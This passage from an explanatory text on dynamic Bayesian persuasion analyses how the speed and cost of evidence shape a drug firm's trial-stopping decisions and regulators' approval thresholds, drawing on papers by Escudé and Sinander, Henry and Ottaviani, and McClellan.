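p²(1−p)² v″(p) = (2r/κ²) v(p).

In their *Supplement to “Slow persuasion”* (2023), Escudé and Sinander give the solution as a multiple of

H(p) = p^a (1−p)^(1−a), with a(a−1) = 2r/κ² and a > 1.

We can check this by differentiating the logarithm of H, which gives H′/H = (a−p)/(p(1−p)). Differentiating again and simplifying gives H″ = a(a−1)H/(p²(1−p)²), as the equation requires. The exponent a is close to 1 when evidence is fast or the firm is patient, and large when evidence is slow or the firm is impatient.

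The mirror image of H, (1−p)^a p^(1−a), solves the same equation. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so it cannot be part of v below 2/3. Above 2/3, the line 3p − 1 solves the full equation. If the firm continues there, v is that line plus a multiple of the mirror image.

Suppose first that the firm stops at 2/3. Then v(2/3) = 1 and, below that, v(p) = H(p)/H(2/3). Using the formula for H′/H, the slope of v just to the left of 2/3 is

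(a − 2/3)/(2/9) = 9a/2 − 3.

The slope just to the right is 3. Stopping can be optimal only if the corner doesn't point downwards, so the left slope must be at least 3, which requires a ≥ 4/3. The value a = 4/3 corresponds to 2r/κ² = 4/9, or κ²/r = 9/2. The firm therefore continues past 2/3 if κ²/r is above 9/2, stops there if it is below, and is indifferent if it equals 9/2.

If the firm continues, the two pieces meet at 2/3 with a common height V and a common slope. On the left, the slope is V(9a/2 − 3). On the right, it is 3 from the line, plus (V − 1)(3/2 − 9a/2) from the mirror image. Setting the two equal and solving gives

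V = (3a + 1)/(6a − 3).

When κ²/r is 9, a is about 1.187 and V is about 1.11. The firm would get 1 if it stopped. It would get 1.33 in the static model, because the envelope there is the straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 2 at belief 1.

### The same answer from the firm's expected earnings

We can check the result without a differential equation by calculating what the firm expects to earn at each later date if the belief is now 2/3 and the trials never stop. After time t, the hospital uses the drug if the log-odds are at least as high as they are now. If the drug works, the log-odds have risen by κ²t/2 on average, with a standard deviation of κ√t, so the hospital uses it with probability Φ(κ√t/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the drug doesn't work, the hospital uses it with probability 1 − Φ(κ√t/2).

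Use of a working drug earns the firm 2, and use of a useless one loses it 1. Its expected flow payoff at time t is therefore

(2/3) · 2Φ − (1/3)(1 − Φ) = (5/3)Φ − 1/3.

The expected payoff starts at 1/2, because the belief is at first equally likely to be just above or just below the threshold, and it rises towards 4/3 as the evidence reveals the truth. By continuing, the firm gives up a sure payoff of 1. The expected payoff passes 1 when κ²t reaches 2.83, which takes 283 patients in the trial from the previous section, with σ = 10.

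Averaging these payoffs with the discount weights gives

V = 1/2 + 5/(6√(1 + 8r/κ²)).

This agrees with the earlier formula, since 2a − 1 = √(1 + 8r/κ²). Both equal 1 when κ²/r is 9/2 and about 1.11 when κ²/r is 9.

If the firm discounts at 1 percent a month, κ²/r in this trial equals the number of patients it can enrol per month. The table shows how the firm's position changes with that number.

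| Patients per month (κ²/r) | Payoff from never stopping, at belief 2/3 | Best choice at 2/3 | Value at 2/3 | Value at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | Stop | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.87 | Stop | 1 | 0.49 |
| 4.5 | 1 | Either | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.11 | Continue | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.30 | Continue | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Static model | – | Reveal everything | 1.33 | 1 |

The expected payoff from continuing would take almost 24 years to pass 1 with one patient a month, and about two years and seven months with nine.

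The last column is for a firm that starts at a belief of 1/2 and so has no sales yet. With one patient a month, the belief reaches 2/3 with probability 3/4, after which the firm earns 1 forever. The delay halves what this is worth, from 0.75 to about 0.38.

The firm continues past 2/3 because it, too, would rather the hospital did not use a useless drug. Once the belief falls below 1/3, both agree that the hospital shouldn't use it. But to get there from 2/3, the belief has to pass through the range where they disagree, and there the firm loses sales it would like to keep. If evidence arrives quickly, the belief soon leaves this range, and the firm accepts the loss.

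If evidence is slow, the firm stops running trials when the belief reaches 2/3, and it gains nothing from evidence at higher beliefs. A firm that starts at 0.8 could run trials until the belief fell to 2/3, but its payoff is linear in the belief over that range, so it would earn the same on average without them.

The firm keeps running trials whenever the belief is below 2/3, however slow the evidence, because trials cost it nothing in this model. It continues even as the belief sinks towards 0. From a prior of 1/2, the belief therefore ends at 0 or 2/3 if κ²/r is below 9/2, and at 0 or 1 if κ²/r is above 9/2.

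## How much less is revealed when evidence comes slowly?

A firm that can enrol nine patients a month keeps testing its drug until the truth is known, while a firm that can enrol only one a month stops as soon as the hospital's belief reaches 2/3. The second firm's hospital therefore learns less, however long it waits. Escudé and Sinander prove that, whatever the sender and receiver want, slower evidence never leads the sender to produce more of it in total and often leads her to produce less.

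### How to compare totals

The sender provides evidence wherever her value v exceeds her present payoff u, and stops where the two are equal. Starting from a prior p₀, the long-run belief is therefore either p₋, the nearest level at or below p₀ where v equals u, or p₊, the nearest such level at or above p₀. From a prior of 1/2, these beliefs are 0 and 2/3 for the slower firm and 0 and 1 for the faster one.

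To compare totals, we need a definition of "more information" that doesn't depend on who uses it. The statistician David Blackwell supplied one in the early 1950s. One body of evidence is more informative than another if every decision maker would do at least as well with it, whatever his payoffs. Equivalently, we can produce the second by garbling the first. For example, suppose two of four drugs work. Full disclosure puts the two good drugs in one bin and the two bad ones in another, so the belief that a drug works is 1 for the first bin and 0 for the second. Moving one bad drug in with the good ones garbles this evidence, and the beliefs become 2/3 and 0. So the pair {0, 1} is more informative than {0, 2/3}.

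Given the same prior, one pair of long-run beliefs is more informative than another if its lower belief is at least as low and its higher belief is at least as high. In slow persuasion, this is because a sender with the wider pair shows the receiver all the evidence that takes the belief to the narrower pair, and then shows more.

### Why a tighter cap means less evidence

When the cap on intensity rises, the sender can still do everything she could before, so her value v cannot fall at any belief. Her present payoff u doesn't change, because it depends only on what the receiver does at each belief. Wherever v exceeded u before, it still does, so the points where she stops can only move outwards.

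A sender with a tight cap on her rate of information could produce as much evidence in total as one with a loose cap, but it would take her longer. She may prefer to produce less, because extra evidence can lower her payoff before raising it, and a slower rate prolongs the period when her payoff is lower.

A looser cap never hurts a receiver who values information, and it can help him suddenly. When κ²/r is below 9/2, the hospital ends at a belief of 0, where it doesn't use the drug, or 2/3, where using it is worth 3p − 2 = 0. Either way, the trials have gained it nothing. If the firm continues past 2/3 instead, the hospital's expected payoff at time t after reaching that belief is (2/3)(2Φ − 1), where Φ is, as before, the chance that it is then using a drug that works. Averaged with the discount weights (assuming that the hospital discounts at the same rate as the firm), this comes to

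(2/3)/√(1 + 8r/κ²),

which is 0.4 when κ²/r is 9/2. At that speed the firm is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Raising the cap slightly above it is therefore worth almost nothing to the firm, but it lifts the hospital's value at 2/3 from 0 to 0.4.

The sender's patience affects the total amount revealed in the same way as the speed of evidence. Changing the speed of learning only rescales time, so we can measure time by s = κ²t. The discount factor e^(−rt) then becomes e^(−(r/κ²)s), so r and κ affect the sender's problem only through r/κ². A sender who is ten times as patient stops at the same beliefs as one whose evidence arrives ten times as fast. In the drug trial, a firm that discounts at 4 percent a month must be able to enrol more than 18 patients a month before it goes on to full disclosure, compared with 4.5 for a firm that discounts at 1 percent. How long the hospital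 takes to learn a given amount still depends only on κ.

A tight cap can also raise the lower long-run belief. In an example from Escudé and Sinander, the receiver has three actions, which we can think of as investors putting 0, 1 or 3 a month into a project whose managers care only about funding. The investors put in 1 once their belief in the project reaches 1/2, and 3 once it reaches 3/4. Suppose the belief starts at 0.6. If evidence is fast, the managers keep releasing it until the belief reaches 3/4 or sinks towards 0, and they get the top level of funding with probability 0.8. If evidence is slow, they stop when the belief reaches 3/4 or falls to 1/2, because stopping at 1/2 protects their current funding of 1. The belief then reaches 3/4 with probability only 0.4. Solving Escudé and Sinander's indifference equation shows that the managers switch between these two policies when κ²/r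 is about 1.1.

Escudé and Sinander point out that speed doesn't affect how much is revealed in total when there are only two actions and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. One example is the firm that wanted a regulator's approval whether or not its drug worked. Once the regulator's belief reaches 0.5, the firm has the highest payoff it can get, so it stops there at any speed.

### The static model as an upper limit

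The concave envelope is never below v, so it exceeds u wherever v does. A static sender therefore provides information at every belief where a slow sender would. The static sender's two target beliefs, P₋ and P₊, lie at least as far out as p₋ and p₊, so a slow sender never reveals more in total than a static one.

As the cap grows without bound, the sender's value v converges to the envelope. We already know that v rises with the cap and stays between u and the envelope, so it approaches some limit. Take any belief p between two others, p′ and p″. The sender can run evidence at full intensity until the belief reaches p′ or p″, which takes almost no time when the cap is very high. Her limiting value at p is therefore at least the weighted average of her limiting values at p′ and p″, so the limit is concave. The envelope is the smallest concave function on or above u, and the limit never exceeds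 it, so the two are equal.

The long-run beliefs must then also converge. Suppose p₋ stayed some distance above P₋ however high the cap was. The sender stops at p₋, so v equals u there. But the envelope lies strictly above u between P₋ and the prior, so a gap between v and the envelope would remain at p₋, which contradicts the fact that v approaches the envelope as the cap rises.

For the drug firm, the value at a belief of 2/3 falls short of the static value of 4/3 by roughly 10r/(3κ²) when evidence is fast, so doubling κ² halves the shortfall. Its long-run beliefs match the static ones exactly once κ²/r passes 9/2. With other payoffs, they may never match exactly. Suppose the sender's payoff is p²(3 − 2p), which climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. From a low prior, a static sender aims for 0 and 3/4, because the line from the origin touches the curve at 3/4. A slow sender's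 value v bends upwards from 0 until she stops at p₊, so at p₊ it is steeper than the line from the origin to that point. The payoff curve must be at least as steep as v there, or v would be below the payoff at beliefs just under p₊. But the payoff curve is steeper than the line from the origin only at beliefs below 3/4, so the slow sender always stops short of 3/4, although she gets closer as the cap rises.

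### What happens as the cap approaches zero

In the drug example, the long-run beliefs are 0 and 2/3 for every positive cap below the threshold, so a sender with a very tight cap eventually reveals as much as one with a cap just below the threshold. If the cap is exactly zero, however, the belief never moves from the prior.

Suppose the firm can enrol only one patient every ten months and starts at a belief of 1/2. If the drug works, reaching 2/3 takes 139 patients on average, or about 115 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the firm's value is 0.047, compared with 0.38 at one patient a month. The firm still runs the trials, because they are free and even a remote chance of sales is better than stopping. Lowering the cap on enrolment further pushes the firm's value towards zero but doesn't change its strategy.

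Escudé and Sinander attribute the difference between the two limits to how v converges. As the cap rises, the largest gap between v and the envelope across all beliefs shrinks to zero, which forces the stopping points to converge too. As the cap falls, v falls to u at each belief, but the largest gap between them does not shrink to zero. However slow the evidence, the wait is short from some beliefs just below 2/3, so v is still close to 1 there while u is 0.

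### Why jumps rule out full disclosure

A sender whose payoff is p², where p is the receiver's belief, discloses everything however slowly evidence arrives. An equal chance of moving the belief up or down by the same amount always raises her average payoff, so she never has a reason to stop. The drug firm's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 2/3. Escudé and Sinander prove that any jump at a belief strictly between 0 and 1 prevents full disclosure if evidence is slow enough.

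Full disclosure requires v to exceed u at every belief between 0 and 1. The paper's description of the value function then implies that v is convex over all beliefs, including the one where u jumps. As evidence slows, v approaches u at each belief. But a limit of convex functions is convex, and a convex function cannot jump at a belief between 0 and 1. So when evidence is slow enough, v is no longer convex, and the sender stops short of certainty.

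The economic reason is the same one that stops the drug firm at 2/3. If a sender at the edge of a jump lets evidence flow, she immediately loses half the jump on average, and the slower the evidence, the longer she has to wait for the gain she hopes to get from certainty.

### When the players disagree only about the facts

So far the firm has held back evidence because it wants the drug used at beliefs where the hospital doesn't. Now suppose their interests are the same, and using the drug is worth 3p − 1 a month to each, where p is that party's own belief. If they also share a prior, the hospital always does what the firm would do in its place. The firm's payoff is then 0 for beliefs up to 1/3 and 3p − 1 above that, with no jump, and the firm discloses everything however quickly or slowly evidence arrives.

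But suppose they start from different priors, 1/2 for the firm and 1/5 for the hospital. Each knows the other's prior and attributes the difference to judgement, not hidden information. In static persuasion, the firm still does best by disclosing everything. Both players then become certain of the truth, and the hospital acts exactly as the firm would if it knew the state and chose the action itself, which is the best outcome the firm could get. Escudé and Sinander credit this result to Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016).

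The result depends on shared interests, and Alonso and Câmara study many cases without them. In one case, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new policy, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician assigns these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat assigns them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Because the bureaucrat is already more optimistic, the politician expects full disclosure to reduce effort. The best pilot study for the politician reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's expectation rises from 1.7 to 1.83. The politician thinks this will happen with probability 0.9, and the bureaucrat with probability 0.6.

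We can follow the firm's and the hospital's beliefs together as evidence slowly arrives, because each piece of evidence multiplies both players' odds by the same likelihood ratio. The firm's odds start at 1:1 and the hospital's at 1:4, so the firm's odds are always four times the hospital's. The hospital starts using the drug when its belief reaches 1/3, or odds of 1:2. The firm's odds are then 2:1, and its belief is 2/3.

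The firm faces the same problem as in the example we have already solved, because the hospital uses the drug only once the firm's belief reaches 2/3, and the firm then earns 3p − 1. If κ²/r is below 9/2, the firm stops at 2/3. Its own belief ends at 0 or 2/3, and the hospital's ends at 0 or 1/3.

The firm stops even though it expects more evidence to move the hospital's belief closer to its own. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show roughly that when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior. Here, the firm expects full disclosure to raise the hospital's belief from 0.2 to 0.5 on average. If the firm stops when its own belief reaches 2/3, it expects the hospital's belief to average only 0.25. But full disclosure would take time, and in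 the meantime the hospital would act on beliefs that still depend on its prior. Whenever the firm's belief was between 1/3 and 2/3, the hospital would not use the drug, although the firm would think it should.

Escudé and Sinander prove that this happens for any difference in priors, however small, if evidence is slow enough and at least two actions are each best at some belief. With different priors, the receiver switches actions at a belief where the sender strictly prefers one of the two actions, so her payoff jumps. They conclude that an organisation may not get all the evidence produced even if it uses contracts to align its members' interests.

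A small disagreement matters only at very low speeds. Let k be the ratio of the firm's prior odds to the hospital's, with the firm the more optimistic. The hospital then starts using the drug at a firm belief of k/(k + 2). Repeating the slope comparison from the previous section at that belief shows that the firm discloses everything only if κ²/r is above

2(k − 1)²/k.

The table applies this to a firm with a prior of 1/2. The last column gives the firm's value when κ²/r is 1.

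| Hospital's prior | Firm's belief when the hospital starts using the drug | κ²/r above which the firm discloses everything | Firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 14.2 | 0.20 |

In the static model, the firm's value would be 1 in every row. Escudé and Sinander prove in general that the sender's value falls as the receiver's prior moves further from the sender's in either direction. Whatever the sender believes, a receiver whose prior is closer to hers chooses an action she considers at least as good.

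### Who should fund climate research?

Escudé and Sinander say that conflicts of this kind arise in climate policy. Suppose a funding body commissions climate research to influence a policymaker who starts from a different prior. In the model, a more patient funder produces at least as much evidence in total as a less patient one. With payoffs like those in the drug example, a sufficiently patient funder pays for research until the question is settled. A less patient one may stop once the evidence is just strong enough to secure the policy it favours.

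The difference can be large. Suppose the funder's prior odds that warming will be severe are four times the policymaker's, so the threshold for full disclosure is again κ²/r = 9/2. We can measure the speed of research by the time 4/κ², after which someone who started at even odds still has a 16 percent chance of leaning the wrong way. A funder who discounts at 1.5 percent a year discloses everything only if that time is less than about 59 years. For a funder who discounts at 0.1 percent, the limit rises to about 890 years.

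The example assumes that the funder and the policymaker would agree on what to do if they agreed on the facts. Escudé and Sinander defend this assumption by saying that disputes over climate policy are usually about how much warming to expect, and much less about how to respond to a given amount. But people with different discount rates can accept the same forecast and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing warming. A funder and a policymaker who differed in that way would have a conflict of interest even if they had the same priors.

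### Which results depend on the model's assumptions?

The proof that a tighter cap means less evidence requires only that loosening the cap adds to the sender's options and doesn't change how the receiver responds to each belief. The result therefore still holds if evidence costs money, as long as raising the cap doesn't also raise the price.

The results for caps near zero depend much more on evidence being free. If the belief starts at 1/2, the firm that could enrol one patient every ten months would not begin trials that cost more than about 0.1 a month, a tenth of what it would earn at a belief of 2/3. Costs to the receiver matter too. In the game that Che and colleagues study, information takes time and costs both sides something, and neither can commit to what it will do later. A hospital that had to pay anything to follow the trials would ignore a firm that planned to stop at 2/3,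 because it would be no better off with those trials than without them.

The restriction to Markov strategies rules out a threat that could deter the firm from stopping at 2/3. At that belief the hospital is indifferent between using the drug and not using it, so it would lose nothing by refusing the drug until the trials resumed. If the firm expected this, stopping there would earn it nothing. Equilibria that allow such threats could therefore involve more disclosure than the Markov ones.

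With more than two states, the outcome may not converge to the static model's as the cap rises. A single stream of evidence cannot produce every distribution of beliefs, as the trial with three possible average scores showed. If the sender's best static test leads to a distribution the stream cannot produce, no cap is high enough for her to match it. The comparison between tight and loose caps should still hold, because a looser cap still leads her to stop later on the same path.

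The firm stops at 2/3 because the hospital could drop the drug after bad news. If adoption were permanent, later bad news wouldn't hurt the firm, so it would no longer have this reason to stop. But the hospital would then have a reason to wait for better evidence before adopting, which it doesn't have when it can change its decision every month.

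## When does a sender stop the evidence if delay is costly?

Unlike the hospital, a regulator approves a drug once and for all, so the firm has no sales to lose by testing. But trials cost money and take time, and at some point a drug that is doing badly is no longer worth testing. In the models that follow, evidence arrives at a fixed rate and the sender chooses only when to stop the evidence.

### Wald's test with one player

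In Wald's original problem, the same person pays for the evidence and makes the decision. Suppose the regulator ran the trial itself and enrolled 100 patients a year. With σ = 10, the learning speed κ is 1 per year. Suppose also that a year of trials costs 0.05, a twentieth of what a correct decision is worth. The regulator's best plan is to continue the trial while its belief is between 0.135 and 0.865, approve at the upper threshold and reject at the lower one.

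Each further year of the trial costs the same, but its value depends on the current belief. A few results can change the decision when the belief is near 0.5 but rarely when it is near 0.9, where the belief also moves more slowly. The upper threshold b solves (2c/κ²)Ψ′(b) = 1, where c is the cost per unit of time and Ψ is the function from the expected-time formula. The thresholds don't depend on how long the trial has lasted, because money already spent changes neither the cost of the next patient nor what the regulator can learn from the result.

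Wald's problem turns into persuasion when one player controls the evidence and another makes the decision.

### Influence without private information

In *Influence through ignorance*, Brocas and Carrillo (2007) study a leader who can end a public flow of evidence. One of their examples is the chair of a hiring committee, who decides when to stop discussing a candidate and call a vote. Evidence costs the chair nothing, and everyone hears it at the same time, so she never knows more than the committee. She gains influence because she can call the vote when the committee's belief suits her and prolong the discussion when it doesn't.

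Their working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), measures this influence by how often the decision maker takes the leader's favourite action when it is the wrong one. Suppose the committee hires at a belief of α or more, and the chair wants the candidate hired whether or not he is any good. Starting from a belief p below α, she lets the discussion run until the belief reaches α or sinks towards 0. It reaches α with probability p/α, and a share 1 − α of the candidates hired at that belief are bad. Dividing by the prior probability of a bad candidate gives

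Pr(hired | bad) = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−α)/α].

With a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 2/3, the committee hires half of all bad candidates. With the drug firm's prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5, the formula implies that 3/7 of bad drugs pass the best static test.

A middle option can make the chair more cautious. Suppose the committee offers a permanent post at beliefs of 0.8 or more and a temporary one between 0.4 and 0.8. The chair values a permanent post at 1 and a temporary one at y. If the belief falls to 0.4, she can call the vote and get y, or she can continue the discussion in the hope of reaching 0.8, which happens with probability 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. She therefore stops at 0.4 if y is above 1/2. The discussion is then worthless to the committee, because it ends at a belief of 0.4 or 0.8, and at each of these the committee is indifferent between two options. If she continues instead, the committee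 learns enough to reject some bad candidates.

The leader has less influence over a decision maker who can investigate independently. Suppose the regulator in the drug case can learn the truth at a cost of 0.1. Approving at belief p earns it p, and investigating earns it 0.9, so it approves without investigating only at a belief of 0.9 or more. If trials are free, the firm now seeks a belief of 0.9, and its chance of approval drops from 0.6 to 1/3. The regulator never investigates, but it decides correctly 97 percent of the time instead of 70. Brocas and Carrillo prove that the leader keeps some influence as long as investigating has any cost for the decision maker. According to a news release from their university, USC, competition between sources also weakens the effect and can sometimes remove it.

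### When does the firm give up?

Now let the firm pay for its trials. It earns 1 from approval, and the regulator approves at a belief of 0.5. A year of trials again costs c = 0.05, κ is 1, and for now there is no discounting. The firm stops as soon as the belief reaches 0.5, so it has only one number to choose: the belief a at which it gives up. Its expected payoff is

W(a) = h − (2c/κ²)[(1 − h)Ψ(a) − Ψ(0.3)], with h = (0.3 − a)/(0.5 − a).

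Here h is the chance of approval, and the rest is the cost per year times the average length of the trial. (The formula has no term for successful trials because Ψ(0.5) is 0.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

Ψ(a) + (0.5 − a)Ψ′(a) = −κ²/(2c).

If we substitute the formulas for Ψ and Ψ′, the logarithms cancel and leave

a(1 − a) = c/(κ² + 4c).

The right-hand side is 1/24, so the firm gives up when the belief falls to 0.044. It wins approval with probability 0.56, compared with 0.60 in the static model, and the trial takes 1.8 years on average.

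We can find the same answer with a concave envelope. Morris and Strack showed that the average cost depends only on the beliefs at which the trial ends, so we can subtract (2c/κ²)Ψ(p) from the firm's payoff at each belief p and draw the envelope of the result. The envelope's straight piece runs from 0.044 to 0.5. It cannot start at 0 because Ψ grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The prior does not appear in the equation for a, so a firm that reconsiders its plan halfway through the trial chooses the same stopping point, whatever belief it has reached.

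| Cost per year | κ | Belief at which the firm gives up | Chance of approval | Average years | Firm's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.211 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.46 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.04 |

A higher cost makes the firm give up sooner, which lowers the chance of approval. A noisier test also lowers that chance. Halving κ has the same effect on the stopping belief as quadrupling the cost, because only the ratio c/κ² matters. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that both effects on the chance of approval hold for any delay cost that rises at least in proportion to time.

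As κ falls, the average trial first gets longer and then shorter. When κ falls from 1 to 0.5, the firm settles for less evidence, but each piece takes so much longer to gather that the average trial nearly doubles in length. When κ falls to 0.25, the firm gives up so readily that trials get shorter again. Once c/κ² exceeds about 1.31, a firm that starts at 0.3 does not begin a trial.

### Who loses when the firm stops early?

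The firm loses about 0.13 compared with the static model. Roughly 0.09 of this is the cost of the trials, and the rest comes from the lower chance of approval.

The regulator is no worse off when the firm gives up at 0.044. The firm abandons 6 percent of the drugs that work, but it also wins approval for only 40 percent of those that don't, instead of 43 percent. The two changes cancel exactly, so the regulator is still right 70 percent of the time, as in the static model. Patients who would have benefited from the abandoned drugs lose, and patients who would have been given a useless drug gain.

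This changes if the regulator requires stronger evidence. At a belief of 0.9, it strictly prefers to approve, so the regulator is worse off whenever the firm abandons a promising drug.

### Who should decide when the evidence is enough?

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, compare three ways of dividing authority between an informer, who pays for research on a drug, and an evaluator, who approves or rejects it. Both see the results as they arrive, and both discount the future at the same rate. The informer wants approval whether or not the drug is good, while the evaluator wants it only if the drug is good. The informer can always stop the research, so it controls the lower threshold, the belief at which research is abandoned. The three arrangements differ in who controls the upper threshold, the belief at which the drug is approved.

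Under informer authority, the firm can apply only once, and the regulator must then approve or reject for good. The firm applies as soon as the belief reaches 0.5, as in the drug case above. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to drug screening in the early twentieth-century United States, where the American Medical Association's council judged drugs on whatever evidence their suppliers presented and could not ask for more.

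They prove that the firm's payoff approaches the static optimum as its research cost and the discount rate go to zero. In our example, a shrinks towards 0 as c does, and the chance of approval rises to 0.6. The firm doesn't have to commit to a test in advance, because it never wants to depart from its original plan. But the firm must be unable to hide its results, and the regulator must be unable to require more research.

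With no commitment, the regulator can send the firm back for more evidence. Congress moved towards this arrangement in 1938, after a drug containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. At a belief of 0.5, approval is worth nothing to the regulator, so it loses nothing by waiting and more evidence could help. It therefore always demands a belief above 0.5. A higher approval threshold makes the firm give up sooner, because approval requires more evidence. When the firm gives up sooner, the regulator lowers its threshold, because waiting now carries a greater risk of losing a drug it would like to approve. In equilibrium, each side's threshold is the best response to the other's.

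Under evaluator commitment, the regulator announces a bar before the trial and commits to keeping it fixed. Henry and Ottaviani associate this with the 1962 amendments that followed the thalidomide disaster. The regulator chooses a lower bar than it would without commitment. Near its preferred bar, a small reduction barely lowers its payoff, but the firm then continues the trial at beliefs where it would otherwise have quit, and the regulator gets extra evidence without paying for it.

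To compare the arrangements, suppose both sides discount at 10 percent a year and the rest of the drug case is unchanged. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good drug, loses 1 from approving a bad one and gets 0 from rejecting. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Firm gives up at | Regulator approves at | Good drugs lost | Bad drugs approved | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
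|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | 0.05 | 0.50 | 7% | 40% | 0.425 | 0 |
| Evaluator commitment | 0.11 | 0.81 | 25% | 8% | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| No commitment | 0.13 | 0.87 | 32% | 4% | 0.077 | 0.124 |

Both sides do better with commitment than without it, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that this holds in general. However, when the belief reaches 0.81, the regulator has to refrain from asking for more evidence, even though it would like a little more. If the firm expected the regulator to ask, the firm would give up sooner.

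Whether informer authority or evaluator commitment is better depends on discounting and the cost of research. If research were free and nobody discounted, commitment would be ideal, because the regulator would demand certainty and the firm would supply it. Henry and Ottaviani show that informer authority yields the higher total payoff once research is costly enough. When research is costly, the firm abandons too many good drugs under every arrangement, but it abandons the fewest when it has authority. A regulator that ignores the firm's costs and profits also sets too high a standard for approval from society's point of view.

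This conclusion depends on counting the firm's profit as a social benefit with the same weight as the regulator's payoff. In the table, informer authority has the highest total, 0.425 against 0.243 for commitment. But the regulator gets nothing from it, and the total counts the harm from a bad drug as no larger than the firm's profit on it. If the regulator's gains and losses from approval were both multiplied by w, neither side's behaviour would change, because the regulator's thresholds depend only on the ratio of those gains to losses. The total would stay at 0.425 under informer authority and become 0.114 + 0.129w under commitment, so commitment would have the higher total once w exceeded about 2.4. That condition seems easy to meet when a harmful drug can kill people.

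Henry and Ottaviani reach a related result by adding a price that patients pay to the firm. The price is a transfer, so it doesn't change what is best for society, but it makes patients more reluctant to accept the drug and the firm more eager to sell it. They find that informer authority is better only when the price is above a certain level, because a regulator acting for patients is then too strict.

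### How much evidence can a regulator demand?

A regulator that can commit to an approval threshold can gain a good deal by requiring a belief above 0.5. Suppose it doesn't discount, so it cares only about how the firm will respond. If a year of trials costs the firm 0.05, the regulator's best threshold is about 0.9. The firm then gives up when the belief falls to 0.107, and it wins approval 24 percent of the time. The regulator decides correctly in 89 percent of cases instead of 70 percent, and the firm's payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.11.

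If a year costs 0.5, the best bar is only about 0.57, which raises the regulator's accuracy from 70 to 72 percent. At any bar above about 0.63, the firm doesn't start a trial, and accuracy stays at 70 percent. A high bar therefore helps most when testing is cheap. When testing is expensive, even a bar that would be too low for cheap trials can keep the firm from starting one.

Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that cares about the firm's costs and profits as well as patients' health. If the drug looks unpromising at the outset, the trial may cost more than the information is worth to society, even though the firm would pay for a small chance of profit. The regulator then does best to set the approval standard so high that the firm doesn't run the trial. They compare this to the FDA's review of early evidence before it lets a company test a drug on people. The FDA put 8.9 percent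 of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold and later authorised about half of those.

In all these results, approval is assumed to be irreversible. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani relax that assumption in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), where the regulator can withdraw a drug after launch.

### Should the bar fall when a trial goes badly?

If a regulator commits to an approval threshold of 0.9, the firm stops providing evidence when the belief falls to 0.107. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, points out that the regulator could do better by lowering the threshold at that moment. If it lowers the threshold to 0.8, the firm continues until the belief falls to 0.084 and has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 0.8 first. The regulator gains because it would otherwise have rejected, and it prefers approving at 0.8. In our example, its accuracy rises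 from 89.5 to 90.9 percent.

The regulator can repeat this step, and McClellan proves that the best rule is a continuous version of it. The bar starts at a fixed level and stays there until the firm is about to quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the bar just enough to keep the firm from quitting. It never raises the bar again, even if the results improve. When the evidence falls to a fixed floor, lowering the bar further is no longer worthwhile, and the regulator rejects the drug. The bar at any moment depends on the lowest point the evidence has reached, even though that low point provides no further information about the drug.

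The regulator lowers the bar only because the firm can leave at any time. If the firm could choose whether to take part only at the outset, a fixed bar would be best. A regulator that ran its own trials would also use a fixed bar, as in Wald's problem.

We could look for the effect of a falling bar in approval records. Drugs approved after long trials would be more likely to have had a bad spell and passed at a lower standard, so a larger share of them would be bad. With a fixed bar of 0.9, one approved drug in ten would be bad regardless of how long its trial lasted.

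McClellan shows that, if the firm has no private information, the outcome of this rule can also arise in equilibrium without commitment, even though the regulator would like to raise the bar again when results improve. Henry and Ottaviani add that, when research is very costly, informer authority still gives a higher total payoff than regulator authority with a falling bar, because the bar never drops below 0.5.

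A firm may know something about its drug before the trial begins, perhaps from animal studies. The regulator would like to set a lower bar for firms with good reason for optimism, but then every firm would claim to be optimistic. McClellan finds that the regulator can address this by offering a fast track. A firm that reports good prospects starts with a low bar, but if its results fall to a set level, the bar jumps up and only afterwards starts to come down. This makes the fast track less attractive to a pessimistic firm, which thinks its results are more likely to fall that far. The regulator does need commitment in this case, because by the time the bar is due to rise, raising it hurts both sides.

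McClellan sees both features in American drug regulation. The FDA has offered faster routes to approval since 1988, and it can remove a drug from them if the drug's trial results are poor. In 2018, after many Alzheimer's drugs had failed, the FDA proposed dropping one of the criteria for success in trials, and observers expected this to encourage companies to keep trying. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because the Alzheimer's change applied to a whole field, whereas the model describes one firm with one drug, and because a regulator might also lower its standards when patients have no other treatment.

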